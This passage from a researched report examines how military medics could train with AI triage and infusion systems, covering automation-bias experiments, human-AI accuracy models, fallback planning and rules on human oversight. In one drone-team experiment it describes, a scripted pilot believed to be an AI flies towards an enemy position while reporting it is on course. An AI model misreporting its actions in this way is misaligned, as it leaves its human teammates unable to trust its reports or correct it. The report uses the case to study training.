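The best evidence concerns the third stage, and most of it comes from the same Berlin laboratory. In a 2008 experiment described in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had students run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid normally raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and suggested how to deal with it.

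The 23 students included in the results first learned to find and fix faults by hand. They then trained with the aid, and the researchers warned all of them that it could fail. During this training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for about half the students and worked perfectly for the others.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the figures were 22% and 18%. The warned group had learned from one failure what the others had learned in training. That failure happened on a simulated spacecraft, but in a mass-casualty incident it could kill someone.

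The benefit was narrow, though. At the end of the test the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with no real difference between the groups. An earlier study that Bahner and colleagues cite found the reverse, that wrong diagnoses in training made people check diagnoses more carefully but did not make them more watchful when the aid was silent. A medic who has practised with an app that overlooks casualties may therefore be no better at catching a wrong ranking, and a course would need to include deliberate failures in each of the system's functions.

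The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues was larger, with 88 students. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Everyone then saw either five or 20 correct diagnoses in a row before the aid gave a wrong one. The table shows how many students followed this later wrong diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses before the test | No earlier failure | Earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
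| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 | 2 of 44 |

The overall difference is statistically significant, but nearly all of it comes from the students who met the second failure soon after the first. When the second failure came after 20 correct diagnoses, the groups differed by one person. These numbers are too small to show that the benefit fades. In the longer sessions, students who had seen an early failure also checked more thoroughly throughout (on average 97% of the necessary readings, against 92%). Still, the one-person difference is a reason not to assume that one planted failure will protect a medic for a year.

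Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to disprove it, but four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen. An instructor who only counted checks would have passed them. Asking trainees to say each reading aloud might help.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, an earlier review that Manzey co-wrote, is much more pessimistic. It concludes that complacency "cannot be overcome with simple practice" and that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The review is probably right about warnings and practice with a system that always works. In the first Berlin experiment of 2012, the researchers told students to check the aid's diagnoses, and between 36% and 50% still followed a wrong diagnosis. But the drop from nine students to two suggests that training with real failures can prevent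 many of these errors, though not all.

Checking the system also takes time. In the 2008 experiment, students who had seen the aid miss faults looked up about a third more information per minute while nothing was wrong. They could do this with a mouse click, but a corpsman would have to walk to each Marine, so training that only leads to more checking could leave people waiting longer. With 40 casualties, it would be more useful to teach the few situations in which the system tends to be wrong.

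### Practising with an AI teammate

Triage and treatment systems may increasingly behave like team members, requesting information and acting on it. In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) tested training for this kind of teamwork. In each of 30 teams, two participants served as the navigator and photographer of a simulated drone. They believed that the pilot was an AI, but it was a researcher in another room following a script.

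All teams had a slide course and a practice mission. Ten teams received only basic training. Ten received "calibration" training, in which the slides described the pilot as still in development and prone to mistakes. During their practice mission, the pilot was slow to respond, and a researcher prompted the participants to send their message again. The other ten received "coordination" training, in which the pilot set an example by sending or asking for essential information after 20 seconds instead of the 60 allowed in the normal script.

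Each team then flew five 40-minute missions. Sometimes the equipment failed, for example when the photographer's flight data disappeared. The pilot also sometimes misunderstood messages and set the wrong speed and height, and it once flew towards an enemy position while reporting that it was on course.

Teams with coordination training were more likely to overcome the pilot's failures than teams with basic training. They also photographed targets more efficiently and more often shared information without being asked. Calibration training did not improve performance. Participants who had it kept more trust in the pilot when trust was measured with a single question, but the difference was not significant on a longer questionnaire.

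The weak result for calibration training fits the Berlin findings, because practising with slow replies does little to prepare people for a pilot that misreports its course. The result for coordination training is more surprising. The researchers had expected it to help with equipment failures, where it made no difference, so someone should repeat the experiment before an army bases training on the result. If the effect is real, medics who practise with a triage system that keeps prompting them for missing information might get into the habit of supplying it.

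The participants in these experiments were students and other young adults, not medics, and they worked at screens with no real casualties. Chen and colleagues cite a review of 76 studies of human-autonomy teams that found the same limitation across the field, with most of the work done in laboratories. A convincing trial, which does not seem to exist, would train one group of medics with deliberate system failures and another with a system that always worked. Both groups would then face a large simulated incident in which the system made mistakes and finally stopped working.

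### What armed forces do

The US military's medical leaders plan for machines to share the work. *Automating the Survival Chain and Revolutionizing Combat Casualty Care* (Talley, Gurney and colleagues, 2024) proposes "human-technology teaming", in which decision aids and automation support the people who treat casualties. This includes digital twins, which are computer models of individual casualties that could help predict what each one will need. The approach depends on accurate data about battlefield care, which armed forces mostly lack.

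*Demonstrating Tactical Combat Casualty Care in Simulated Environments* (Little, Rivera-Nichols and colleagues, 2025) describes a project by the Army's research centre for telemedicine. Medics and other trained carers treat a simulated casualty while wearing microphones, cameras and wrist sensors. The centre expected to record about 2,500 procedures by March 2025 and to use the recordings to train software that fills in the casualty's treatment card automatically.

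Under the protocol, these sessions are for research, not for educating or assessing the carers. That is understandable, because the sensors only record and there is no advice to practise with yet. But once the software works, medics will need to learn to check it. In the protocol's sample timeline of a 22-minute scenario, the carer spends almost six minutes on documentation, some of it while doing other things. Automating the card could free much of that time for the patient. But if the software recorded a drug the medic never gave, a surgeon reading the card might withhold that drug.

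Cole, Simmons and colleagues (2025) argue in *Readying Military Medicine for AI-Enabled Warfare* that military medical education and doctrine have not kept up with AI. They want realistic simulation exercises to include AI scenarios and medical staff to be trained to work with AI. *Transforming Military Healthcare Education and Training* (2025) recommends starting with teachers, who need to use AI competently before they can build it into courses with their students.

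*Leading the Transformation* (Brendel, 2026), an article from the US military's medical university, describes this second proposal as a roadmap from the first year of medical school through specialist training. Under the roadmap, clinicians are expected to check an AI's output against established medical standards. One of the student co-authors uses AI daily to write practice questions, and during a hospital rotation it helped him identify a diagnosis that others might have missed. This experience is useful, but he had time to think and colleagues to ask. It is also mostly experience of AI being helpful, which the Berlin experiments suggest is poor preparation for cases where it is wrong.

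These plans are also mainly for doctors, but the person alone with 40 casualties is more likely to be a corpsman or a rifleman. The U.S. Army's *Shifting the Paradigm* argues that close combat troops will have to keep critically wounded soldiers alive until help comes, and that casualty care should be a top training priority for them. So the people most likely to depend on a machine with no medic nearby would be among the last to benefit from changes at a medical school.

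The last two stages of the course would fit best in large exercises, because only these provide enough casualties and confusion. In *Modern Combat Requires Warrior Medics Modeled After Machaon*, Cannon (2026), a trauma surgeon who served several combat tours, writes that large exercises typically neglect medical elements or let medics opt out. Cannon thinks medical teams need these exercises to find out whether their equipment works and their plans hold up. This is one surgeon's judgement, and it does not deal with AI. But if medics stay out of an exercise, they can't use it to practise with a triage system.

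Combat units have had earlier opportunities to practise with autonomous systems. Brewer, Baker and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, describe a 2020 experiment at Fort Carson, Colorado, in which soldiers in crewed vehicles worked with armed robotic ones in live-fire gunnery and tactical exercises while researchers assessed trust within the crews. An army that can arrange such exercises with armed robots could also arrange them with medical devices such as infusion pumps.

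Ryseff wants soldiers to use prototypes in exercises now, with safety limits, because those who wait for finished products may have to learn in combat. A prototype can change a great deal before it reaches a platoon, so some of what soldiers learn will be out of date. They would still gain general experience working with a machine that makes mistakes, and designers would see how people use their product when tired.

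### Whether practice breeds dependence

When trainees practise with a system, the machine does part of the job. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that relying on automation weakens skills, though the Norwegian trial does not. If it does weaken them, a course meant to make people safer could make them more dependent on the system.

The first Berlin experiment offers some evidence that practising with an aid need not damage people's ability to diagnose faults without it. The 56 students worked in 40-minute blocks, and those with an aid had it for three blocks, or two hours, before having to manage without it. They then diagnosed faults as accurately as they had before getting the aid, and faster.

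Students whose aid had only given a diagnosis, or a diagnosis and a list of actions, had become better since the first block at keeping the oxygen level within its limits during a fault. Those whose aid had also carried out the actions had become slightly worse at this, having stopped practising the part of the job that the machine had taken over. The effect was weak, but Manzey and colleagues point out that skill loss normally builds up over months or years, which a two-day experiment can't reproduce.

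They suggest that a medium level of automation, in which the aid recommends and the person acts, may be a good compromise. That suits a hospital ward but is less suitable for the corpsman, who would use a controller mainly because it keeps working when the corpsman walks away.

Practising without the machine is the obvious alternative, so the course begins and ends with unaided sessions. These can be short, at least for simple skills such as triage, which the Bavarian paramedics recovered in 45 minutes. But the Berlin experiment can't show that unaided sessions prevent dependence, because it used them to measure skill and did not compare students who had them with students who didn't. It is also unknown whether they would prevent dependence in medics.

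Unaided practice is also likely to be cut first when a timetable is too full, because trainees perform worse without the machine and the session looks like a step backwards. Courses for American medics and corpsmen already leave little time for mass-casualty response, and the Berlin students needed a session of about four hours just to learn their simulation by hand. An army could protect unaided practice by making it part of the certificate.

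### When the machine does better alone

Practice might also fail because people make the system's results worse. In the Toronto simulation of hospital transfers, fewer patients died when the AI agent ran alone than when trauma experts worked unaided. If adding a person to a good system makes it less accurate, armed forces might do better to leave the person out.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants rejected correct advice from the AI in 20.8% of trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%. Even if they found the right answer every time they rejected incorrect advice, they were at least 11 percentage points less accurate than if they had accepted all of the advice.

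*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of one cause. In its example, a disease affects one patient in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. If we consider a flag from just one of them, without knowing the other's result, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both flag the patient using separate evidence, the chance is 83.1%.

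If the AI only repeats what the doctor has already seen in the same X-ray, its flag adds no information, and the chance of disease is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats the flag as independent evidence will believe the chance is 83.1% and may treat a healthy patient. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect. A corpsman makes it by suspecting heavy bleeding because of a Marine's racing pulse, then counting the app's result as separate evidence, when the app used the same pulse and the Marine is only frightened.

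In the general model, a person and an AI estimate some quantity, such as how much blood a casualty has lost. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. The average squared errors are then:

- Medic alone: 1/(p + m)
- AI alone: 1/(p + s)
- Medic with the AI's advice: 1/T + 2λs/T², where T = p + m + s

Here p is the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, m is the precision of the medic's own information, and s is the precision of the AI's information. Higher precision means smaller errors. The λ term is the penalty for overlap between the medic's information and the AI's, and it disappears if there is no overlap.

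In the table, p and m are 1 and the overlap is 0.7. Someone with no information about the casualty would have an error of 1. The last column applies to a medic who correctly allows for the overlap.

| Precision of the AI | Medic alone | AI alone | Medic with AI | Medic with AI, no double-counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (weak) | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 (similar to the medic) | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
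| 1.4 (stronger) | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

The medic does slightly worse with the weak AI, because the harm from double-counting outweighs the benefit of the new information. With an AI about as good as the medic, the pair does better than either one alone. The stronger AI does better alone than when paired with the medic.

The width of the middle range, where the medic and the AI perform best together, depends on their overlap, the share of the AI's information that the medic already has. If the overlap is less than half, the AI's advice always improves on the medic's own judgement. Above a higher limit, 0.75 in this example, the pair is never the best choice, and the better of the two should decide alone. As AI improves and people's use of it doesn't, the AI alone eventually performs best at any overlap above zero.

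Training can shift these limits. A medic who has learned to ask what the app based its answer on will count the same information twice less often, and Amin and colleagues expect this to extend the range in which people add something. But the bottom row shows that the gain may be small. Even a medic who uses the stronger AI perfectly only matches it, because it already has nearly all of the medic's information.

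The model assumes that people know exactly how accurate the AI is, but operators who haven't practised with it don't. It also leaves out people who distrust an AI and ignore it, although they caused much of the loss in the experiments on overriding.

In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with AI help and generally used it well. They missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit and followed wrong advice in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the share of missed chances rose to 64.5%. This looks like correlation neglect, which means treating sources that agree as if they were independent. Teams that were good at answering questions were not necessarily good at using AI, which suggests that armed forces should train and test the two skills separately.

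Knowing the subject gives people only limited protection against an AI's mistakes. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about teaching. When the AI gave a wrong label with no explanation, tutors made the wrong decision 66% of the time and members of the public 75.5%. When the label came with only a written explanation, the two groups did not differ significantly.

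One way round the problem is to have people and machines judge different things. Ryseff, like Amin and colleagues, recommends building AI that detects what people miss, and would do so even if the AI then scored lower on its own. The corpsman could likewise concentrate on evidence the app lacks, such as a rigid abdomen or a Marine who has stopped making sense. But dividing up a task also has drawbacks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing an AI's top two answers to hard questions made people 17.4 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right, but did not help them significantly when it was wrong. People who instead worked on parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers showed less sign of over-reliance, but on the questions the AI got right, they were 25 percentage points less accurate than those who had seen its answers.

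None of these experiments involved medics or casualties. If the results carry over, a corpsman with an accurate triage system should not review all 40 rankings, because doing so would take time and probably make them less accurate. Practice should teach the corpsman to accept most of the rankings and to recognise the few worth checking.

That still doesn't justify leaving the person out of training, because these comparisons cover only the times when the AI is working. Someone who adds nothing to its accuracy then may be the only one who can treat the casualties when it stops, provided they have also practised working without it.

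## Fallback plans and what makes them work

A corpsman who has practised without the machines can take over when they stop, but only for one Marine at a time, so a fallback for a mass-casualty emergency needs more than a competent person.

### What a fallback needs

Any fallback has to meet five conditions:

1. People can tell that the system has failed. A blank screen is obvious, but a triage ranking that stopped updating ten minutes ago looks just like a current one.
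2. They know when to switch. Without a rule such as "if the phone hasn't reconnected after a minute, use the card", they may waste time trying to restart it.
3. They have time to hand over before patients come to harm.
4. Someone or something can do the job instead.
5. The supplies are within reach, such as triage cards, pens, hand-operated cuffs and ordinary tourniquets.

Automatic checks can help with the first condition. The program that Snider and colleagues built to supervise a tourniquet and an infusion pump checks for problems every 15 seconds. But it uses the same blood pressure sensors as the pump's controller. If a faulty sensor gave a falsely healthy reading, the controller would stop pumping and the supervising program would not detect the error.

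The usual fallback plan is for a person to take over. This can meet the fourth condition on a quiet hospital ward, but usually not in a mass-casualty incident. The corpsman could take over treatment of only six Marines in the first hour, so the other 34 would have no working fallback.

Other fallbacks need less of a medic's time:

| Fallback | Example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler device | A hand-tightened tourniquet, a drip with a clamp | Can't respond if the patient gets worse |
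| Written protocol | A card with a few yes-or-no triage questions | Covers only the cases its writers foresaw |
| First aid by comrades | Riflemen pressing on wounds | Can't replace blood or stop internal bleeding |
| Lower standard of care | Checking each patient less often | Misses some patients who deteriorate |

A lower standard of care can let one medic look after many more patients. If each Marine needs five minutes of attention an hour, the corpsman can look after 12 of the 40. If the army's doctors had agreed beforehand that 90 seconds an hour would do after a system failure, the corpsman could look after all 40. Some Marines who would have lived with closer care would probably die, but the other 28 would no longer go without care.

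Agreeing on the standard beforehand matters because people struggle to devise one under pressure. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 59 studies, describes a cancer service that adopted rules for rationing chemotherapy during an attack, giving priority to patients with threatened organs or worsening pain. A corpsman has only minutes to work out such rules, compared with the days that cancer doctors may have.

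The best fallback works without anyone having to act. If a self-tightening tourniquet had a mechanical lock that held when the battery died, the Marine wearing it would be safe for a while even if no one noticed the failure.

### Fallback modes in medical devices

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has a standard for medical closed-loop controllers, *Medical electrical equipment* (2007). It applies to adaptive and fuzzy controllers, among others, so it would cover both types that Rodgers and colleagues tested on pigs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that manufacturers follow the standard, including its clause on fallback modes. A fallback mode is the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops operating normally.

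FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives the example of a device that is delivering a drug when its sensor comes loose:

1. The device can't fix the fault itself, so it alerts the user.
2. It switches to "open-loop" mode, in which it keeps delivering the drug at a preset level without responding to the patient.
3. Its screen shows why it switched, how to fix the problem, how much of the drug the patient has had and how the vital signs have changed.
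4. The user steps in.
5. Before automatic control resumes, the device asks what treatment the user gave in the meantime, so that it can stay within its safety limits.

A fallback that carries on at a preset level gives the user time, but the amount depends on the level. A litre of blood lasts about eight minutes at 120 mL a minute and 50 minutes at 20 mL a minute. At the faster rate, the blood might keep a patient in shock alive but could run out before a busy medic came back, while at the slower rate it would last but might be too little. The manufacturer has to choose the rate without knowing how long the patient will be alone.

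The FDA recommends that manufacturers consider how quickly users can react, whether they can reach the controls and what training they need. It also recommends testing whether users can carry out the tasks the fallback mode requires. This is sound advice for a nurse with one or two pumps, but a lone corpsman could not respond in time if a software fault put 40 controllers into fallback mode at once.

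Taking over can also be harder than it looks, because a controller can mask how ill a patient is. The FDA warns that a device may keep a vital sign steady by giving more and more treatment, so the patient monitor never sounds an alarm. A medic who takes over from a failed pump might find a Marine in much worse condition than the last blood pressure reading suggested. A display of how much fluid the pump had been giving would help, as would a warning when it had run at full speed for too long.

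The IEC's 2020 amendment requires equipment to be able to log its target, the patient's measurements and the treatment. Such logs help investigators work out what went wrong. But a corpsman with 39 other patients has no time to read a log and would need a one-line summary.

Machines that work under remote supervision can also lose contact with their supervisor. According to *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations* (Jacobsen, Wester and colleagues, 2025), many AI systems then halt, wait for a person or rigidly follow a preset protocol. An evacuation vehicle that halts in view of enemy drones could get its passenger killed. Jacobsen and colleagues suggest making the AI the fallback for the person, so that it takes charge until the link returns and then reports what it did and how confident it was. They developed the idea for seaports and have not tested it.

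### Ranking the alternatives in advance

Armed forces prepare for lost communications by ranking four means in advance: primary, alternate, contingency and emergency (PACE). The primary means normally works best. The alternate does the same job almost as well, the contingency is slower or more limited, and the emergency means is the last resort. A unit might list a data network, voice radio, a satellite phone and a runner. Everyone learns the order and when to move down it, so two groups that lose contact will try the same means next.

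An army could rank means of triage in the same way. For Donham's platoon, the plan might look like this:

| Rank | Means of triage | What it depends on | When to move down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Drones and an app rank all 40 Marines | Drones, radio link, phone | No update for two minutes |
| Alternate | The corpsman enters findings into the app | Phone | The phone fails |
| Contingency | The corpsman sorts people with a printed card | Card, enough light | The corpsman is hurt or can't stop treating |
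| Emergency | Unhurt Marines treat the worst bleeding they can see | First-aid training, tourniquets | – |

This plan meets the second condition well because the last column tells people when to switch. It also avoids the common weakness of relying on means that can all fail together, such as four radios that one jammer can block, because its last two means don't need a phone or a radio. But a written plan does not show that people can carry it out. If the corpsman has never used the card, nobody knows how long it would take to sort 40 Marines with it.

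The explosion in Beirut's port on 4 August 2020 showed the value of alerting hospital staff through different channels. The American University of Beirut Medical Center used text messages, pagers and WhatsApp. Hitti, Hadid and colleagues (2024) report in *Beirut Port Blast* that damage to the phone network delayed the text messages, but pager alerts and messages over Wi-Fi arrived promptly.

### When one event disables both

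A common-cause failure is a single event, such as a power cut, that disables both the system and its fallback. Let q be the chance that the system fails and r the chance that the fallback fails for reasons of its own. Let b now be the share of system failures that also disable the fallback. The chance of losing both is

q × (b + (1 − b) × r).

Suppose an automated system fails in 10% of emergencies, and in 30% of those failures the same event also disables the fallback. In the rest, the fallback has a 10% chance of failing by itself. In 1,000 emergencies, the system fails 100 times. The same event disables the fallback in 30 of those, and the fallback fails by itself in seven of the other 70. Both therefore fail in 37 emergencies, or 3.7%. If the failures were independent, both would fail in only 1%.

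The table shows the chance of losing both when the system fails in 10% of emergencies.

| Share of failures that also disable the fallback | Fallback otherwise fails 10% of the time | Fallback otherwise fails 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 3.7% | 3.1% |
| 60% | 6.4% | 6.0% |

Making the fallback ten times as reliable barely helps if it shares a weakness with the main system. When 30% of the main system's failures also disable the fallback (b = 30%), the improvement lowers the risk that both fail from 3.7% to 3.1%. Reducing b to 10% without improving the fallback lowers that risk from 3.7% to 1.9%.

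The same reasoning applies to adding a third means. A second electronic fallback that the same jamming would disable lowers the risk only from 3.7% to 3.1%, while a cheap printed card that jamming can't affect lowers it to 0.37%, even if the card also fails one time in ten.

A person who is the fallback for too many patients adds little protection. If the corpsman can take over in time for only six of the 40 Marines, r is 85% for a Marine picked at random. With b still at 30%, that Marine's chance of losing both the system and its replacement is about 9%, compared with 10% with no fallback at all.

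In the earlier example, where the system failed in one emergency in four, a fallback that always worked saved two more of the 40 Marines on average. If b is 30% and r is 10%, the fallback works in 63% of system failures and saves about 1.3 more Marines.

All these percentages are illustrative, and b is especially hard to estimate because a shared weakness may not show until an emergency. Disasters probably raise both q and b, since the event that injures people can also damage equipment. *Exploring the health challenges of affected people in the 2023 Khoy earthquake* quotes an Iranian emergency worker whose hospital lost electricity just as crowds arrived. Staff had to register every service by computer, and the worker said "we didn't know how to send the patient for a scan". This is one person's account, but it describes a computer system and the staff who relied on it failing at the same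 time.

Cyberattacks have similar effects. Some have disabled pagers, telephones and electronic doors as well as patient records. According to accounts that Straw and colleagues collected partly from Reddit, patients died while staff could not reach the coworkers they needed. These accounts are hard to verify, but planners should still give staff a way to call for help that works when the network is down.

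### When hospitals go back to paper

Good evidence about a hospital losing all its computers during a mass-casualty incident is hard to find. In a similar case, the Beirut hospital's computers kept working after the explosion, but the hospital ran out of the electronic records it had prepared.

One hospital had recently replaced its pre-prepared paper charts with an electronic disaster system when more than 360 casualties arrived within three hours. The system had 200 blank records, each with a matching wristband that staff had to scan to activate the record. The records ran out in the first hour. Creating more required both registration and IT staff, and loading them all slowed the system down. Staff used back-up paper charts in the meantime.

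The plan also failed the second and fourth conditions. Only certain trained people could switch the system to disaster mode, and none of them was in the emergency department when the port exploded. Only registration staff knew how to activate the records, and they couldn't keep up. Many patients went home with little or no record of their treatment. But treatment went quickly, perhaps partly because the hospital had dealt with more than 15 mass-casualty incidents in 17 years and held yearly drills. Hitti and colleagues recommend keeping printed charts ready and training nurses and others to activate records.

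Some hospitals plan to start on paper in a mass-casualty emergency. After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, two of the city's emergency departments stocked envelopes, each containing a wristband, pre-signed orders and forms, all stamped with the same number. A doctor told MDedge, a medical news site, that this was "much faster" than entering patients into the electronic system. Staff who start on paper also don't need to notice a computer failure or decide when to switch.

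Soroka hospital in southern Israel used paper on a much larger scale during the attack of 7 October 2023. It received 673 casualties in about 24 hours, up to 83 in an hour. Staff recorded most clinical information on paper and entered it into the computers later. In *October 7th 2023 mass casualty incident in southern Israel* (2024), Gozlan, Abuhasira and colleagues advise hospitals to decide beforehand between paper and computers, use the chosen method in drills and make the forms easy to fill in. Paper can keep treatment going, but it is a poor way to trace missing people. Ten patients left Soroka without being identified.

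On 13 October 2021, ransomware locked every computer at Hillel Yaffe Medical Center, a 546-bed Israeli hospital, and full recovery took eight weeks. *When all computers shut down* (Abbou, Kessel and colleagues, 2024) compared those weeks with the same period in 2019.

| Weekly average | 2019 | 2021, after the attack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department visits | 2,480 | 2,084 | Down 16% |
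| Operations | 243 | 143 | Down 41% |
| Beds occupied | 83% | 64% | Down 19 points |
| Births | 86 | 79 | Not significant |
| Heart catheterisations | 27 | 28 | Not significant |

Staff labelled blood samples by hand, reported results by phone and photographed scans with their smartphones. They ordered only critical laboratory tests and kept transfusions to a minimum, because they could no longer look up patients' blood types. The hospital in effect adopted a lower standard of care, and senior doctors moved to the front line to decide who really needed tests or a bed.

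The hospital kept delivering babies and treating heart patients largely because it could send other patients elsewhere. Ambulances took people with mild and moderate injuries to other hospitals where possible, and the national news told the public about the attack. So the figures don't show how well working on paper would have gone with a normal number of patients, let alone with hundreds of war casualties. The comparison with 2019 also spans the COVID-19 pandemic, which may explain part of the fall.

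Sending patients to other hospitals can harm people there too. Straw and colleagues cite a study of hospitals near one that hackers had attacked. Among people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. Few such patients reach any one hospital in a few weeks, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A larger American study estimated that deaths among hospital patients rose by 34% to 38% during ransomware attacks.

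One attack can also affect neighbouring hospitals directly. *Residency Program Preparedness for Prolonged Downtime*, by Paul, Bilger and colleagues, describes a ransomware attack in September 2020 on an American hospital system with 400 facilities. Inpatient services at their university hospital had no computers for seven days. A hospital that plans to send patients to a sister hospital could lose both to the same attack, which is a common-cause failure.

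### Staff who had never used paper

When a cyberattack hit Ireland's health service, many staff had never recorded anything on paper. *A resilient workforce* describes how more experienced colleagues taught them to use the new forms. Radiologists went back to printing film, and staff communicated through personal phones, Gmail accounts and the post. These methods worked, but they depended on colleagues who remembered the old ways of working, and hospitals will have fewer of those people to teach others as they retire.

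Doctors at an American trauma centre were less positive. *Impact of Trauma Hospital Ransomware Attack on Surgical Residency Training* (2018) reports a survey of trainee surgeons and interviews with their seniors about a two-month computer shutdown. The hospital was probably Erie County Medical Center in Buffalo, where hackers demanded about $44,000 in April 2017, according to Health Data Management's *Erie County Medical Center*. The study concludes that trainees who had grown up with computers adapted poorly to paper and that the shutdown put them under significant stress. Only 29 trainees responded, and a survey can't measure how many mistakes they made.

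Staff who know how to use paper charts still lose the safety checks that computers provide. During a cyberattack on the American hospital group Ascension, an intensive care nurse nearly gave a critically ill patient the wrong drug because she could not scan it as usual. She had used paper charts for about half her career, The Hospitalist's *US Hospitals Prone to Cyberattacks Like One That Impacted Patient Care* reports. A fallback for a drug scanner therefore needs its own check, such as a second person reading the label aloud, but a mass-casualty incident may leave no one free to do this.

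Short instructions may help people who have no time to learn. In *Insights From a Clinically Orientated Workshop on Health Care Cybersecurity*, clinicians described chaotic switches to paper at night, with no clear leader or protocol. Senior participants suggested kit bags and action cards, which hospitals already use for other major incidents. An action card lists what each person should do first, so it addresses both the second and fourth conditions. The proposal came from table-top exercises, so it still needs a trial.

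### What the rules require

American and European rules on automated systems mostly rely on a person who can step in. Under the White House's nonbinding 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, people should be able to opt out of an automated system where appropriate, and to reach a person when it fails. *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Oesterling, Bhalla and colleagues, 2024) notes that President Biden's executive order on AI built on the Blueprint. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

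A wounded Marine who opted out of the only available treatment would go untreated, and the right to reach a person helps little when that person has 39 other patients.

The European Union's binding AI Act (2024) classes emergency patient triage systems as high-risk. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) explains that the Act does not ban full automation. The Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, and those people must have the competence, training and authority to do so. It also requires robustness, which manufacturers may achieve through backup or fail-safe plans. These plans could include a fallback that is not a person, but the Act doesn't specify one for when the overseer is overwhelmed.

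The Act excludes AI systems solely for military, defence or national security purposes. A triage app made only for an army would therefore be exempt, but one also sold to civilian ambulance services would have to comply for that market. The exclusion covers many of the systems people are most likely to use when no medic is available.

Sharma and Pursiainen think that neither full automation nor simple human override is enough for critical infrastructure such as power grids. They accept full automation for tasks that people are physically too slow to do, such as balancing an electrical load within milliseconds, if designers have built in safeguards. A similar argument applies in a mass-casualty incident, where there are too few people. For crises, they favour "human-in-command", in which people set the goals and limits and the AI works within them. Surgeons could set these for a triage system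 months before an attack.

US defence policy on autonomous systems is mainly about weapons. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If a weapon can't complete an attack within its set limits, it must break off or get further input from its operator. Breaking off is usually safe for a missile, but an infusion pump that stops can kill the patient. The Pentagon's broader AI principles, adopted in 2020, also apply to medical systems and call for the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A medical fallback must also provide another way to treat the patient after the system is switched off.

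In *Losing the Loop*, a US National Defense University essay that does not represent official policy, Annett and Giordano (2026) try to adapt human control to highly autonomous systems. They suggest deeper human involvement when the risk is high and more autonomy, with safeguards, when time is short. These suggestions conflict in a mass-casualty incident, which is both risky and urgent. More usefully, they count authority over a system's design as a form of human involvement. At the highest level of autonomy, they would rely on testing before deployment and on limits written into doctrine.

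The FDA's guidance comes closest to covering a patient with nobody nearby. It recommends that manufacturers consider how much clinical supervision to expect and where people will use the device, including during transport. A company that designs a controller for casualties travelling alone can't reasonably assume that a user will respond to an alarm. But the guidance is not binding, and it leaves the manufacturer to decide how long the patient should be safe without help.

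Regulators could close part of this gap by making manufacturers state how long a patient is safe if a device develops a fault and nobody comes. For a pump supplied with a litre of blood that falls back to 120 mL a minute, that would be eight minutes at most. An army that expected one medic for 40 casualties would then know before buying the pump that it needed a different fallback.
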